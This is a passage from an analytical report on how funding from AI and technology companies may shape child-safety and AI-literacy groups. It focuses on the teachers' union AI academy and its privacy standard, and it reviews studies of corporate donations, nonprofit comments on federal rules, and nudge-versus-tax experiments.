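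Common Sense's earlier ratings give some idea of how it treats companies it works with. In 2025 it rated ChatGPT a moderate risk, although OpenAI was already its partner. It rated Anthropic's Claude a minimal risk, Google's Gemini a high risk and Meta AI unacceptable. The two companies with links to the Institute did better than Google and Meta, but this could reflect real differences between the products. Claude is for adults, and *The Wall Street Journal* had already found serious failings in Meta's chatbot.

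In November 2025 Common Sense and researchers at Stanford reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI were all unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health support. If Common Sense had wanted to protect its partners, it would have had little reason to publish this finding, which concerned the same harm as the lawsuits against OpenAI.

Common Sense's lobbying is stronger evidence of its independence. Less than two years after announcing its partnership with OpenAI, it sponsored AB 1064, a bill that would have imposed obligations on developers and exposed the company to punitive damages. Its classroom lessons mostly teach pupils how to behave, but it has also campaigned for social media warning labels and compulsory age checks.

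The joint measure shows the limits of that independence. Common Sense kept criticising AI companies and demanding rules for them, but it agreed to weaker remedies than it had asked for a few months earlier. A similar compromise in a product test would be harder to see than a clause dropped from a bill, because readers of a safety rating can't tell which tests the group decided not to run.

The Institute could reduce this problem by choosing its tests before it knows which companies will pay, applying them to every product and publishing enough detail for others to repeat them. A university team could then check the results for Claude and ChatGPT by rerunning the tests. Such checks would be much more convincing than a promise that funders have no influence, because the Institute might still censor itself.

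## AI training for teachers paid for by AI companies

In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with 1.8 million members, announced that three AI companies would pay for it to train teachers to use AI. Microsoft pledged $12.5 million over five years, OpenAI $10 million and Anthropic $500,000. The union used the money to set up the National Academy for AI Instruction in Manhattan, at the headquarters of its largest branch, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT).

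A large union should be harder to influence than most of the groups that technology companies fund. Its income comes mainly from members' dues, and the companies contribute only about $2.56 per member a year. The academy is more exposed to their influence, because the union would have to find other funding for it if the companies stopped paying.

### The money per teacher

In its launch announcement, AFT said the academy aimed to support 400,000 educators over five years, about a tenth of American teachers, who teach 7.2 million students. The companies' contributions work out at $57.50 per teacher, or about $3.20 per student. The amount left for teaching is smaller. According to OpenAI, $2 million of its contribution is engineering support, computing and technical guidance. CBS News reported that some of the companies' money will also pay for more training centres, due to open in 2030.

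The academy would have to train 80,000 teachers a year to reach its target of 400,000. The same announcement mentions training "thousands of teachers annually", so most of the 400,000 would probably have to learn from webinars, online courses or colleagues who had attended the academy. The union's site for teaching materials, Share My Lesson, already offers free webinars on its *National Academy for AI Instruction* page. When AFT announced a privacy agreement with Microsoft in September 2026, it described the academy's work but did not say how many teachers had completed any training.

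The $57.50 per teacher could be a generous gift or a cheap way to find customers, depending on how much a trained teacher is worth to a vendor. Suppose, for illustration, that a school licence leaves the vendor $30 per user a year after costs, and that one trained teacher in ten leads to a sale that would not otherwise have happened. Licences for those 40,000 teachers alone would earn the vendors $1.2 million a year, well below the $4.6 million a year they are giving. If each teacher also brought in 18 pupils, the ratio the union uses, the vendors would earn another $21.6 million a year and recover almost the whole five-year pledge in a single year. If only one teacher in fifty led to such a sale, pupils included, they would still roughly break even.

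Most of the commercial value therefore lies in pupils' accounts. Anthropic, whose products are for adults only, can't earn that value, and it gave by far the least of the academy's three funders. The estimate could easily be too high. Education Week (2026) reported that six in ten teachers already used AI in their work, so many future customers would have signed up without the academy. Teachers who trained there might also choose a product from Google, which doesn't fund the academy.

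Some of the products are free for now. Anthropic offers its teaching assistant to schools at no cost and bills for extra usage only if administrators opt in (*Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts*). Administrators can also "see adoption across schools". A free product can save teachers a lot of time and also build a market, since a district whose staff keep their work in one system has a reason to stay with it.

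### Who controls the lessons

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) runs the academy. In its *National Academy for AI Instruction FAQs* (2025), the union said that members were shaping the curriculum and testing the tools, and that it did not endorse any one company. Education Week reported that teachers train other teachers there, "with limited support from developers". In May 2026, the union's president, Randi Weingarten, said the companies had "kept their promises" not to influence the curriculum (Sparks, 2026, *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans*).

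Weingarten has an obvious interest in saying so, but her claim is more believable because she made it while attacking the industry's influence on legislatures. The funding contracts would settle the matter by showing whether the academy has an independence clause, but outsiders can't see them. *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025), a blog post written for union members, complained that neither the contracts nor a full account of the money was public.

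The academy gives the companies useful market research as well as goodwill. The launch announcement promised "feedback cycles" through which developers would refine their tools using classroom experience, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said teachers would be able to tell companies how to make AI that served children better. This feedback could also improve the products. Roy Bahat, who first proposed the academy and was to join its board, belongs to the union but also runs Bloomberg's venture capital arm.

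Neither the launch announcement nor the FAQs name the products that teachers use in sessions. OpenAI's contribution includes computing access to help teachers build and use AI tools, which presumably makes its products convenient to teach with. A list of the products used and the hours spent on each would be more informative than a general promise not to endorse anyone.

The union has described the content of the training in several places. The table sorts these descriptions into four kinds of topic.

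| Topic | What the union or the academy has described |
|---|---|
| Using tools | Planning lessons, improving instruction, finding the right words for a class |
| Checking output | No automated grading unless a person reviews it |
| Protecting pupils | No automated decisions on discipline or placement, no psychological assessment, no surveillance to predict behaviour |
| Questioning developers | "Policy labs", and meetings to help educators "demand tools that work for us" |

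The rules in the second and third rows come from the privacy agreement with Microsoft, which requires the academy to teach that these uses are forbidden. They all concern what teachers do, much as most classroom resources on digital citizenship focus on pupils' behavior. But placing responsibility on users is more reasonable here, because teachers decide whether software grades an essay.

The fourth row is unusual for company-funded training, at least as described. The descriptions are weak evidence of how much time each topic gets, because a course could mention every topic in the table and still spend most of its hours on prompt writing.

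### The arguments for and against taking the money

AFT called the partnership a matter of "strategic necessity, not blind trust". In an email to members at the launch, the union argued that AI was already in schools and that educators, parents and students should shape its use. It also complained that the Trump administration was hostile to public education and had sought a ten-year ban on all AI regulation. It concluded, "No one is going to help us but us."

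The first part of this argument is strong. Education Week's survey found that the share of teachers using AI nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025, and that they still used it mostly for basic lesson plans and administration. These teachers need training whether or not a company pays for it. The union has also been consistent about the shortage of public money. Its May 2026 plan asks the federal government to develop teacher training independent of AI developers, so the union evidently regards company funding as second best.

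Some critics object to training teachers to use AI at all. *An Uncomfortable Union*, an essay in the firstfish newsletter, quotes Emily Cherkin and Denise Champney, who argue that "there isn't a way to use AI ethically" because companies built it on plagiarised work and only a few of them benefit from it. If they are right, a course on ethical use is a mistake even when taxpayers pay for it. Their objection is mostly to AI itself, so it does little to show that company funding distorts the training.

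A more specific complaint is that the union gives its funders publicity. When Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers in July 2026, its announcement quoted Weingarten on the union's work with the company towards a "Gold Standard" for safety and privacy. A commentary published by NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, mocked the quote. It also criticised Anthropic for asking teachers to upload their staff identity cards and encouraging them to upload class lists and attendance records.

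Weingarten had described a standard without praising the product, but in a launch announcement her words would have reassured teachers about their pupils' data. The reassurance came too early. Sparks (2026) reported in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* that Anthropic clarified in August that teachers who uploaded pupils' work might break the federal student privacy law unless their district had approved it. The company did not sign the union's standard until November. ConnectSafely had made a similar mistake when it relied on Meta's guidelines to reassure parents about a chatbot.

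Critics also say that company-funded training teaches people how to use AI but barely covers whether they should. The launch announcement gives this criticism some support, since both of the educators it quoted on using the tools were enthusiastic, and one said the tools were "like a best friend".

But the UFT's president, Michael Mulgrew, has since supported New York City's one-year ban on pupils' use of AI in elementary, middle and most high schools. He wants teachers who have already had AI training to examine the materials before the city considers lifting the ban. Training that helps teachers judge a product can lead them to reject it, though a course in which they mainly practise using the product is less likely to.

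Journalists who cover this subject also have funders. Education Week (2026) discloses that the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, founded by Meta's chief executive and his wife, supports its reporting on educational technology. Education Week says it keeps sole editorial control. Readers of an announcement by the National PTA often got no such funding disclosure.

### The privacy standard

In September 2026 Weingarten and Smith signed the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), a contract of about 30 pages. It forbids a company from training AI models on pupils' or teachers' data, except for narrow safety purposes. The company may not offer features that foster emotional attachment or simulate friendship, and it must report data breaches within 72 hours. Schools decide how long the company keeps their data. A school district that adds these terms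 to its own contract can enforce them, seek damages, and end the contract if the company does not fix a serious breach.

These obligations fall on developers, although they come from a contract rather than a law. An industry-funded group negotiated them with its largest funder, which is evidence that such groups do more than tell users to be careful.

Their reach is limited, however. Microsoft's fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, says that any American school district can opt in to the protections from 1 November 2026. The standard covers products designed mainly for education and excludes general-purpose software, even if a school has a licence for it, so the protection of a pupil's data could depend on which program a teacher opens. The contract lasts two years unless both sides renew it, and Microsoft can leave with 60 days' notice, though terms already in a district's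 contract should remain in force.

Microsoft may still use data for "product improvements" after removing identifying details, though not to train generative models. Sparks points out that this is less protective than it sounds, because AI models can often identify people in anonymised data by combining background facts and writing style. She also notes that none of the research showing this used pupils' data.

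Microsoft also won some allowances. It has until the end of 2027 to complete one of the required certifications, on managing AI systems. Its tools for practising public speaking are exempt from the rules against collecting certain kinds of data.

It isn't clear how much the standard requires the companies to change. In May, Weingarten said they had been slow to accept it because they would have to change their products. Microsoft says in its fact sheet that the commitments "reflect principles Microsoft has long championed", which would mean it had to change little. Both sides have reasons to describe the deal as they do. A lawyer could test their accounts by comparing a district's old contract with the new terms.

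Fairplay's Josh Golin told Common Dreams that the agreement "places an unfair burden on schools" and does not do enough to keep children safe. He wanted legislators to set industry-wide standards that state attorneys general and families could enforce. The standard gives enforcement rights to districts, the academy and the union, but not to parents. Parents would keep their existing legal rights, as under the joint ballot measure in California.

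The arrangement also creates conflicts of interest. The academy calls the standard a "seal of excellence", and the first to sign it was Microsoft, which pays more than half of the academy's budget. Microsoft must also defend the academy and the union, and pay any damages, if a school or user sues them over a Microsoft product, provided Microsoft controls the defence. This is a common commercial term, and it protects members' dues. But if a district sued over harm to a pupil, the union and Microsoft could be on the same side.

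The contract's publicity terms are much better than those in the National PTA's agreements with TikTok. The union can publicly announce that it has expelled a company from the standard. It normally has to give the company five business days to comment first, but the company can't veto the announcement.

The terms for research are better still. Within a year the company must pay for a peer-reviewed study of how well its products serve different groups of pupils, including those with disabilities. The academy or a university chooses the researchers, who control the questions, methods and publication, and the company may not delay or edit the results. Few of the independence clauses that other funded groups describe are this detailed. However, the study does not cover the academy's teaching.

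Anthropic signed a version of the agreement in November 2026, and the terms apply to its existing contracts with school districts, according to *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026). AFT (2026) said this made the standards enforceable in "thousands" of schools. The union was still negotiating with OpenAI in September.

### Whether the union has backed binding rules

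In her May 2026 speech, less than a year after the academy's launch, Weingarten proposed far tighter limits on the industry than the union had sought in 2025. She wanted to end almost all screen use in schools before grade 3 (about age 8), keep AI tutors and similar tools away from elementary pupils, and ban companion chatbots for students under 16. She also called for stronger intellectual property rights and a tax on the largest technology companies to help workers who lose jobs to AI.

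The restrictions on screens and AI tutors would bind schools more than developers. The tax, the property rights and the union's proposed privacy rules would fall directly on companies. When Microsoft signed the standard, Weingarten said the union would "keep fighting" for federal and state law. In a column that month, AFT's *AI safety must be the priority* (2026), she urged officials to act now to make safety as important as innovation. When Anthropic signed, she again said she hoped the safeguards would one day be "embedded in law".

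The proposals also threaten the funders' sales. The Los Angeles school district and New York City, which has the country's largest school system, have adopted similar limits on AI and screens. If most of the commercial value is in pupils' accounts, the union has been campaigning against the most profitable part of its sponsors' market. As Fortune (2026) notes, the privacy standard does not ban AI in classrooms, so the companies can accept it more easily than the rest of the union's programme.

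The union published nine principles on classroom technology in 2024, before the academy existed, and by 2026 it was asking for bans. This shift is the opposite of what critics would predict, and it is strong evidence against the claim that company money stops a group from supporting regulation.

Still, the timing can't show what the union would have done without the money. Public opinion was changing quickly, and at least 38 states had restricted phones in schools by May 2026. A union with no ties to AI companies might have moved sooner or asked for more. The National Education Association (NEA), the country's largest teachers' union, would be the natural comparison, but Microsoft has funded its AI training too.

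The companies may also care more about what teachers use in classrooms than about what the union says in public. A vendor could tolerate a hostile union campaign in Washington if the academy made hundreds of thousands of teachers comfortable with the vendor's products. The union's political independence is fairly well established, but the evidence that the academy's lessons are independent is mostly assurances from the people who run it.

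### Other company money for AI literacy

The funding for the academy is one of the largest gifts of its kind, but companies also fund AI literacy in many other ways. Microsoft's 2025 grant to the NEA for short online courses on AI was only $325,000. Google's charitable arm committed more than $25 million in 2024 to groups that teach about AI, including aiEDU, an American nonprofit that trains teachers and writes lessons. Anthropic has promised $1 million over three years for a cybersecurity programme for schools at Carnegie Mellon University, twice what it gave the teachers' academy.

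A small contribution to a shared standard may have more influence than a large one to a training centre. Code.org, a nonprofit that promotes computer science in schools, has received donations from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. It leads TeachAI, which advises schools and governments on AI, and it supported the draft AI literacy framework that the European Commission and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published in 2025. Education ministries and publishers can build courses around such a framework, so anything it leaves out may be missing from lessons in many countries.

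The draft framework did include deciding whether to use AI for a task at all, so company-supported work can cover the question that critics say it leaves out. But that question still concerns the pupil's choices rather than the developer's obligations.

### What an evaluation would have to measure

No one appears to have independently evaluated the academy's training. Counts of teachers trained would measure only its reach. Attendance isn't good evidence that teachers found the lessons useful either, because they get continuing education credit for the courses (Klein, 2025, *Microsoft, OpenAI Partner With AFT to Train Teachers on AI*).

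The academy could run a good trial fairly cheaply. If more teachers apply than it can take, it could admit teachers by lottery and compare them with those still waiting. Researchers could give both groups AI-written lesson plans with deliberate mistakes and count how many mistakes each group catches. They could also check whether trained teachers stop using AI for the purposes the academy forbids, and whether their pupils learn more.

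To test the critics' claims, the researchers would need to record which company's products teachers use a year after the training, what schools pay for those products, and how often teachers decide against using AI. They should also ask whom teachers hold responsible when an AI product harms a pupil, and which laws teachers would support.

This comparison would show the effect of the training but not the effect of who paid for it. To measure that, the lottery would need a third group of teachers, assigned to a course of the same length from a publicly funded provider with no ties to AI companies. If the academy's graduates favoured its funders' products more than this group did, or were less supportive of regulating them, the critics would have much better evidence.

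## Research on whether corporate gifts change messages and policy

Economists have tested whether corporate donations affect what nonprofits say, and on a much larger scale than anyone has managed with child safety groups. They could do so because American agencies normally have to publish a draft rule, invite public comments and consider them before the rule becomes final. Companies and nonprofits both send comments, which anyone can read, and companies' charitable foundations report their grants to the tax authorities.

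### Company donations and comments on federal rules

*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) combined nearly a million comments that organisations posted on the government's website from 2003 to 2016 with records of grants from foundations linked to America's largest companies. The data included 892 companies that had commented at least once, and about 11,000 nonprofits that had both commented and received a grant from one of the foundations.

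The researchers checked whether each possible pair of a company and a nonprofit had commented on the same rule in a given year. This happened in only 0.175 per cent of cases. They then checked whether it was more common when the company's foundation had given the nonprofit money in that year or the year before.

A simple comparison would partly reflect companies giving to nonprofits in their own field. A drug company may fund health charities, and both will comment on health rules. The researchers therefore also compared each pair with itself at other times. The table shows how much the result depends on the comparison.

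| What the comparison allows for | Rise in the chance of commenting on the same rule, after a recent gift |
|---|---|
| Differences between years | 1.167 percentage points |
| Differences between years, and how active each organisation usually is | 0.727 points |
| Differences between years, and each pair's usual pattern | 0.133 points |
| Each pair's usual pattern, and how active each organisation was that year | 0.080 points |

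The researchers prefer the third estimate and describe it as a 76 per cent increase, because 0.133 is 76 per cent of the 0.175 average. This makes the effect sound larger than it is, because the average covers every possible pair, including many that have nothing to do with each other. Judging by the first row, pairs with a recent gift commented on the same rule in roughly 1.3 per cent of years, and an increase of 0.133 points is only about a tenth of that rate.

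Nearly nine tenths of the difference in the first row disappears when the researchers compare each pair with itself over time. Donors and recipients therefore turn up in the same debates mostly because of lasting similarities between them, as would happen if donors chose nonprofits that already shared their interests. But the method could miss some influence, because if years of steady funding had permanently changed a nonprofit's interests, that change would count as part of the pair's usual pattern.

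The timing is the best evidence that the remaining effect is real. Shared comments became more common after a gift, but in the strictest comparison they showed no link to gifts made the following year. A general similarity between the two organisations would not produce that pattern.

### Whether the comments became more alike

To compare the content of the comments, the researchers turned each one into a vector, a list of numbers that summarised the words it used. Unusual words counted for more than common ones. They measured the similarity of two comments, *a* and *b*, by the angle between their vectors:

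similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the corresponding numbers in the two vectors and adds the results. The bottom corrects for the size of the vectors, so a comment does not score higher just for being long. Two comments with the same mix of words score 1, and two with nothing in common score about 0.

After a recent gift, a nonprofit's comment was more similar to its donor's than was usual for that pair. The difference was 6.1 per cent of a standard deviation, enough to move a typical pair from the 50th percentile of similarity to about the 52nd. It was significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weaker standard than researchers normally require.

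Comments can use similar words to argue opposite positions, so the researchers also compared their tone using lists of negative words. Recent gifts made no clear difference to how similar the tone was. The researchers conclude that companies were not funding opponents who happened to use the same vocabulary. But if gifts often turned opponents into supporters, the tone should have become more similar. The result is only weak evidence against such changes of position, because counting negative words is a crude way to tell whether a group supports a rule.

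One of the researchers' examples shows how hard the comments are to interpret. In 2010, Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which promotes affordable housing and credit for poorer families and minorities. The next year, the bank and the institute both objected that a proposed mortgage rule would make it too hard to borrow. The researchers do not allege deception, and Greenlining, which represents poorer borrowers, had its own reasons to oppose a rule that encouraged 20 per cent down payments.

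### Bought comments and well-timed support

Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations for their results. Nonprofits may change their comments in return for money, or companies may give to nonprofits just when the two happen to agree, which helps those nonprofits afford to comment. The study does not rule out the second explanation, which is a form of selection.

The researchers think that companies would have to target their gifts very precisely for selection alone to explain their results. They found a smaller increase in similarity, again significant only at the 10 per cent level, when they compared companies in the same industry, nonprofits of the same type and rules from the same agency. But such precise targeting is plausible because, as the researchers point out, large companies employ people in Washington who follow the agencies every day.

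Well-timed support can mislead a regulator even when the nonprofit believes everything it wrote. An official who does not know about the gift may count two comments as independent when the donor helped pay for both, and so overestimate how widely people outside the industry share the company's view.

Bertrand and colleagues also collected cases in which money seems to have changed a nonprofit's position. In 2014 the Florida branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, supported a power company's case for weaker energy-saving goals, using words copied from the company's lobbying material. The company had given the branch $225,000. State regulators cited the NAACP's comments when they cut the goals by 90 per cent. The branch's director later said it had been clear that the money depended on supporting the company's position.

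In Missouri, the coal company Peabody stopped funding another NAACP branch after it criticised coal to the federal environmental agency. An executive said, "We only give money to our friends". An experience like this could teach a nonprofit to censor itself without being told to.

These cases show that companies sometimes buy a message, but not how often, because journalists and campaigners found them by looking for wrongdoing. In a companion study, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) make a rough estimate that 6.3 per cent of corporate charitable giving may have a political motive. The rest would have other motives, such as publicity or generosity, but the political part was still two and a half times what companies' political action committees gave to campaigns.

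### Whether regulators listened more

*Hall of Mirrors* also provides evidence on whether these messages affect policy. When an agency publishes a final rule, it explains how it dealt with the comments. This explanation was more similar to a company's own comment, by about 16 per cent of a standard deviation, when a nonprofit that the company had recently funded also commented. In these cases, agencies that regularly cite commenters by name were also more than twice as likely to mention the company.

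The researchers compared companies that had commented on the same rule and controlled for each company's spending on lobbying the agency. But a company that cares enough to mobilise its grantees may also write a better comment or meet officials more often. An agency can also discuss a comment at length to reject it. The study shows that these companies got more attention, but it doesn't show that they got the rule they wanted.

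### Soda companies and health organisations

Aaron and Siegel (2017), in *Sponsorship of National Health Organizations by Two Major Soda Companies*, found that from 2011 to 2015 Coca-Cola sponsored 94 national health organisations and PepsiCo sponsored 13. Boston University's *Probing Soda Company Sponsorship of Health Groups* says the recipients included two diabetes organisations. The researchers later admitted wrongly listing the American Medical Association as a recipient, according to The Pump Handle, a public health blog.

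Coca-Cola probably looks worse than PepsiCo in the study because it disclosed more. It had begun to publish its sponsorships after a scandal over its secret support for an anti-obesity group, while PepsiCo published no such list.

In the same years, the two companies lobbied against 29 public health bills and opposed public health measures in 97 per cent of cases, according to the study's abstract as reported by Corporations and Health Watch (2016). The bills included 12 soda taxes. Aaron argues that sponsorship can "neutralize potential legislative opposition" because health organisations come to depend on the money and feel indebted.

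Aaron and Siegel recorded which organisations took the money and how the companies lobbied. They did not test whether the sponsored organisations changed their positions or said less about soda taxes than similar organisations without sponsors, though either is plausible.

A few cases come closer to testing whether gifts change a charity's position. Save the Children had campaigned for soda taxes in several states and cities, but stopped in 2010, after receiving more than $5 million from the two companies the year before. A children's dentistry association once called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but described the evidence as "unclear" after a $1 million gift from Coca-Cola's foundation. In both cases the change came after the gift, as it would if the money had influenced the organization, though a charity can also drop a campaign for unrelated reasons.

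The Global Energy Balance Network, the anti-obesity group in Coca-Cola's scandal, is the closest match to the complaint about online safety groups. Coca-Cola gave it $1.5 million, edited its mission statement and helped to choose its leaders. The group mainly blamed obesity on a lack of exercise, a message that put responsibility on consumers and suited a company selling sugary drinks. Because Coca-Cola shaped the group so closely, the case is better evidence of what the company wanted than of whether a gift can change an established charity.

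### Industry ties in social media research

Child safety groups and legislators rely on academic research about social media, so companies could also affect the debate by funding researchers. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They looked for authors who, within the three to five years for which the journals require disclosure, had worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, taken their money or written papers with their employees.

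They found such ties for 49 per cent of the articles, but a tie was apparent from the article itself in only 20 per cent. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had ties.

Some of these ties are fairly remote. An article about Twitter would count if one of its authors had written a paper with a Microsoft researcher three years earlier. Articles with more authors are also more likely to count, which helps explain why half of the articles had ties but only 21 per cent of the authors did. Still, the journals' rules require authors to disclose such ties, and readers can't judge whether a tie matters if they don't know about it.

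Editors and reviewers had ties too. Academic editors with recent ties handled about a third of the articles that had an academic editor. The researchers estimate that four in five articles had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a tie. This figure is less certain because they had to estimate anonymous reviewers' ties from those of 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named.

Meta had ties to 14 per cent of the authors, more than any other company. It invites academics to apply for research grants but announces only some of the winners. When the researchers read editors' CVs, they found that published papers and public lists of awards had revealed only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Meta accounted for 61 per cent of the years missing from those sources.

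The study does not separate Meta's grants for Instagram research from the company's other grants. It therefore can't show whether Meta preferred to fund research on teenagers' habits over research on the app's design, the comparison that would matter most for child safety.

It does compare broader topics. Articles on how people share misinformation, many of them experiments with false headlines, had more industry ties than expected, while articles on how platforms work had fewer. This fits the idea that companies fund research on users more readily than research on products. For mental health, the subject closest to most concerns about children, the share with ties was about as expected. But articles in that group might study either users' habits or the design of an app, so a bias toward one or the other would not show up.

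Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether company ties change scientists' priorities or companies choose scientists whose priorities already suit them. A tenth of the authors they studied accounted for 79 per cent of company support. That could mean that companies cultivate a few friendly academics, or that a few academics have the skills to work with very large datasets.

The researchers also have industry ties, which they disclose in detail. One was senior personnel on a $50,000 grant from Meta in 2018, though he says he received none of the money. Two belong to a centre that has taken funding from Microsoft. Bak-Coleman had earlier led *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, which warned about the problem this study measured.

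### Remedies aimed at individuals and remedies aimed at systems

*The i-frame and the s-frame*, by the behavioural scientists Chater and Loewenstein (2022), makes the best-known argument that advice to individuals weakens support for regulation. An i-frame remedy, such as advice to parents about screen time, tries to change how individuals behave within the existing system. An s-frame remedy changes the system itself, for example through a tax or a legal limit on addictive design.

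Chater and Loewenstein spent years on i-frame remedies and now think this was a mistake, partly because the results were "disappointingly modest". They worry more that such remedies draw attention and support away from s-frame ones, and they argue that companies opposed to regulation have long promoted the i-frame for this reason. In their reply to critics, *Where next behavioral public policy* (2023), they say a little more cautiously that companies "presumably" hope the public will see the i-frame as a real alternative. For tobacco, the companies' internal documents support that guess.

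Sunstein (2023) rejects most of this in *Behavioral Science in the Administrative State*. He is a law professor who has held several US government posts and is a leading advocate of nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave people free to choose. He points out that governments also use behavioural science to justify rules for companies, such as fuel economy standards. Britain enrolled about 10 million workers in pensions by changing a default, and it also introduced a levy on added sugar.

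Sunstein also argues that there is no evidence that helping individuals makes larger reforms less likely. His examples show that a government can do both, but nobody can observe whether it would have passed stricter laws if it had never tried nudges. His claim is also too strong if it covers public opinion as well as laws, since several experiments had already found the effect he denies.

Another objection is that many remedies belong to both categories. A law can force a company to build parental controls, for example, but they do little unless parents switch them on. Teaching parents to use them could therefore make a developer obligation work better.

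### The carbon tax experiments

In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments on whether offering people a nudge lowers their support for a tax. The nudge would enroll households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out, and the tax would charge $40 per ton of carbon. In the first experiment, some people could only accept or reject the tax, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither.

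In later experiments the researchers changed the order of the questions, so some people decided on the nudge before considering the tax. They also tested a different pair of policies, a nudge to save for retirement and a higher tax to expand Social Security, the American public pension. The table gives the main results.

| Comparison | People | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it | Significant at the 5 per cent level |
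|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax, first experiment | 201 | 70% | 55% | Yes |
| Carbon tax, repeated | About 400 | 72% | 63% | No |
| Carbon tax, with its costs stressed | About 400 | 46% | 38% | No |
| Carbon tax, with its costs stressed again | About 400 | 45% | 26% | Yes |
| Carbon tax, with an unrelated retirement nudge | About 400 | 44% | 44% | No |
| Carbon tax, order changed | About 400 | 61% | 43% | Yes |
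| Social Security tax, order changed | About 400 | 59% | 41% | Yes |
| Carbon tax, graduates of a public policy school | About 320 | 76% | 59% | Yes |
| Social Security tax, graduates of a public policy school | About 320 | 64% | 54% | No |
| Carbon tax, final experiment | About 380 | 70% | 60% | No |

Support for the tax fell in all nine comparisons where the nudge and the tax addressed the same problem, although four of the declines were not significant on their own. The retirement nudge did not affect support for the carbon tax, so people were not simply reluctant to approve two policies. Even people trained in public policy, more than half of whom had held jobs that influenced it, were less willing to support the carbon tax after considering a nudge aimed at the same problem.

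The final experiment suggests that people used the nudge as a reason to avoid a painful tax. When the researchers told people that the nudge would have only a small effect on emissions, support for the tax was 72 per cent, about the same as without the nudge. It was 73 per cent when they explained that the revenue could reduce other taxes.

### Attempts to find the effect elsewhere

Later experiments by the same group are closer to the question about safety advice. In *Costly Distractions*, Hagmann, Liao and colleagues argue that individual and systemic remedies compete for people's limited attention. In five experiments, they showed people one kind of remedy or the other for problems in climate, finance and health. Those who saw individual remedies then proposed more of them, held individuals more responsible and rated systemic remedies as less effective.

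In *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (2025), Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues asked 303 people in Iran, 308 Australian students and about 620 members of the Australian public to rate sets of climate remedies that were mostly or entirely individual, or mostly or entirely systemic. The mix made no significant difference to participants' support for government policies or to how much responsibility they gave the government.

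The results may differ because of the country or the method. Ghasemi and colleagues did not ask people to propose their own remedies, a task that may have encouraged the earlier participants to repeat what they had just read. The new experiments also had fairly small groups. The larger Australian experiment had about 200 people in each group, so it could easily have missed an effect smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation.

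Ghasemi and colleagues did not offer people a nudge as an alternative to a tax, so their result is not a failed replication of the carbon tax experiments. Results from other studies also conflict. In Japan, people who had filled in a checklist of their energy-saving habits were less willing to support a higher carbon tax. In another study, remembering past environmental actions at first reduced support for a carbon tax, but the effect reversed when people thought about how those actions reflected their values. The effect probably exists in some settings, but people do not always respond to advice this way.

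### What applies to child safety and AI literacy groups

*Hall of Mirrors* applies best to groups that lobby or make public statements, such as the Family Online Safety Institute and the National PTA. A quote for a product launch, like a comment on a rule, is short, easy to produce and easy to time around a gift. Researchers could use the same method on comments about the federal rules on children's privacy, but they would miss much of the money because the study covers only grants from company foundations. Meta paid the PTA partly from its marketing budget, and such payments do not appear in a foundation's tax return.

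The method is also poor at detecting when a nonprofit stays silent because of a gift. If a company's gift led a nonprofit not to comment, the two would have fewer comments in common, and the gift would look harmless. This matters because critics of online safety lessons mainly complain about what the lessons leave out.

A single grant has less chance of quickly changing a curriculum than of changing a comment, because a curriculum takes many people months to write and schools may use it for years. Educators also have their own habits, which probably explain why the study of 408 classroom resources found much the same emphasis on conduct in those with company links and those without. The comparisons of alcohol charities' messages about cancer show that funded and independent groups can differ, but the funded charities had depended on the industry from the start.

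The carbon tax experiments are harder to apply because a carbon tax costs voters money, while a design duty falls first on companies. Most parents would not be looking for a reason to avoid such a duty, so advice about parental controls may do less to weaken their support. Some duties do inconvenience users, such as age checks or an overnight block, and a parent who dislikes those might welcome the argument that good habits are enough. People in the experiments also chose between policies, which a child does not do when learning about passwords.

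People kept supporting the tax when they knew how little the nudge would achieve. That lesson seems to apply to online safety, so a parents' guide that explains what parental controls can't do might help families without making regulation seem unnecessary. However, a company has less reason to pay for that explanation than for the rest of the guide.

### A direct test

Researchers could match each nonprofit that first took money from a technology company in a known year with an unfunded group of similar size, purpose and earlier views. They would then collect and compare everything both groups published for several years before and after that year, including lessons, parents' guides, press releases and testimony. Archived web pages would supply much of this material.

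People who did not know which groups had funding would sort each passage by whether it advised users, called for a developer obligation or did neither. They would also check each text against a fixed list of subjects, such as addictive design and data collection, so that they could count omissions. The effect of funding would be:

effect = (funded after − funded before) − (unfunded after − unfunded before)

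Suppose the share of passages about developer obligations fell from 30 to 22 per cent in the funded groups and from 30 to 27 per cent in the unfunded groups. The estimated effect of funding would be a fall of 5 percentage points, because 3 of the 8 points would probably have happened anyway. This assumes that both sets of groups would have changed in the same way without the funding. Researchers could check this by comparing their trends in the years before the funding began.

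Matching can't fully remove selection bias, since a company may fund a group because it notices that the group is about to change its mind. A funder with more good applicants than money could remove this bias by choosing among them by lottery, and researchers could then compare the groups that won funding with those that didn't.

To test the effect on readers, researchers could randomly assign parents to receive a company-funded guide, the same guide with a section on what companies should have to change, or a leaflet on an unrelated subject. They would then ask the parents whether they supported a specific bill, straight away and again some months later. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in support from 60 to 55 per cent, they would need about 1,500 parents in each group. The first carbon tax experiment had about 100.

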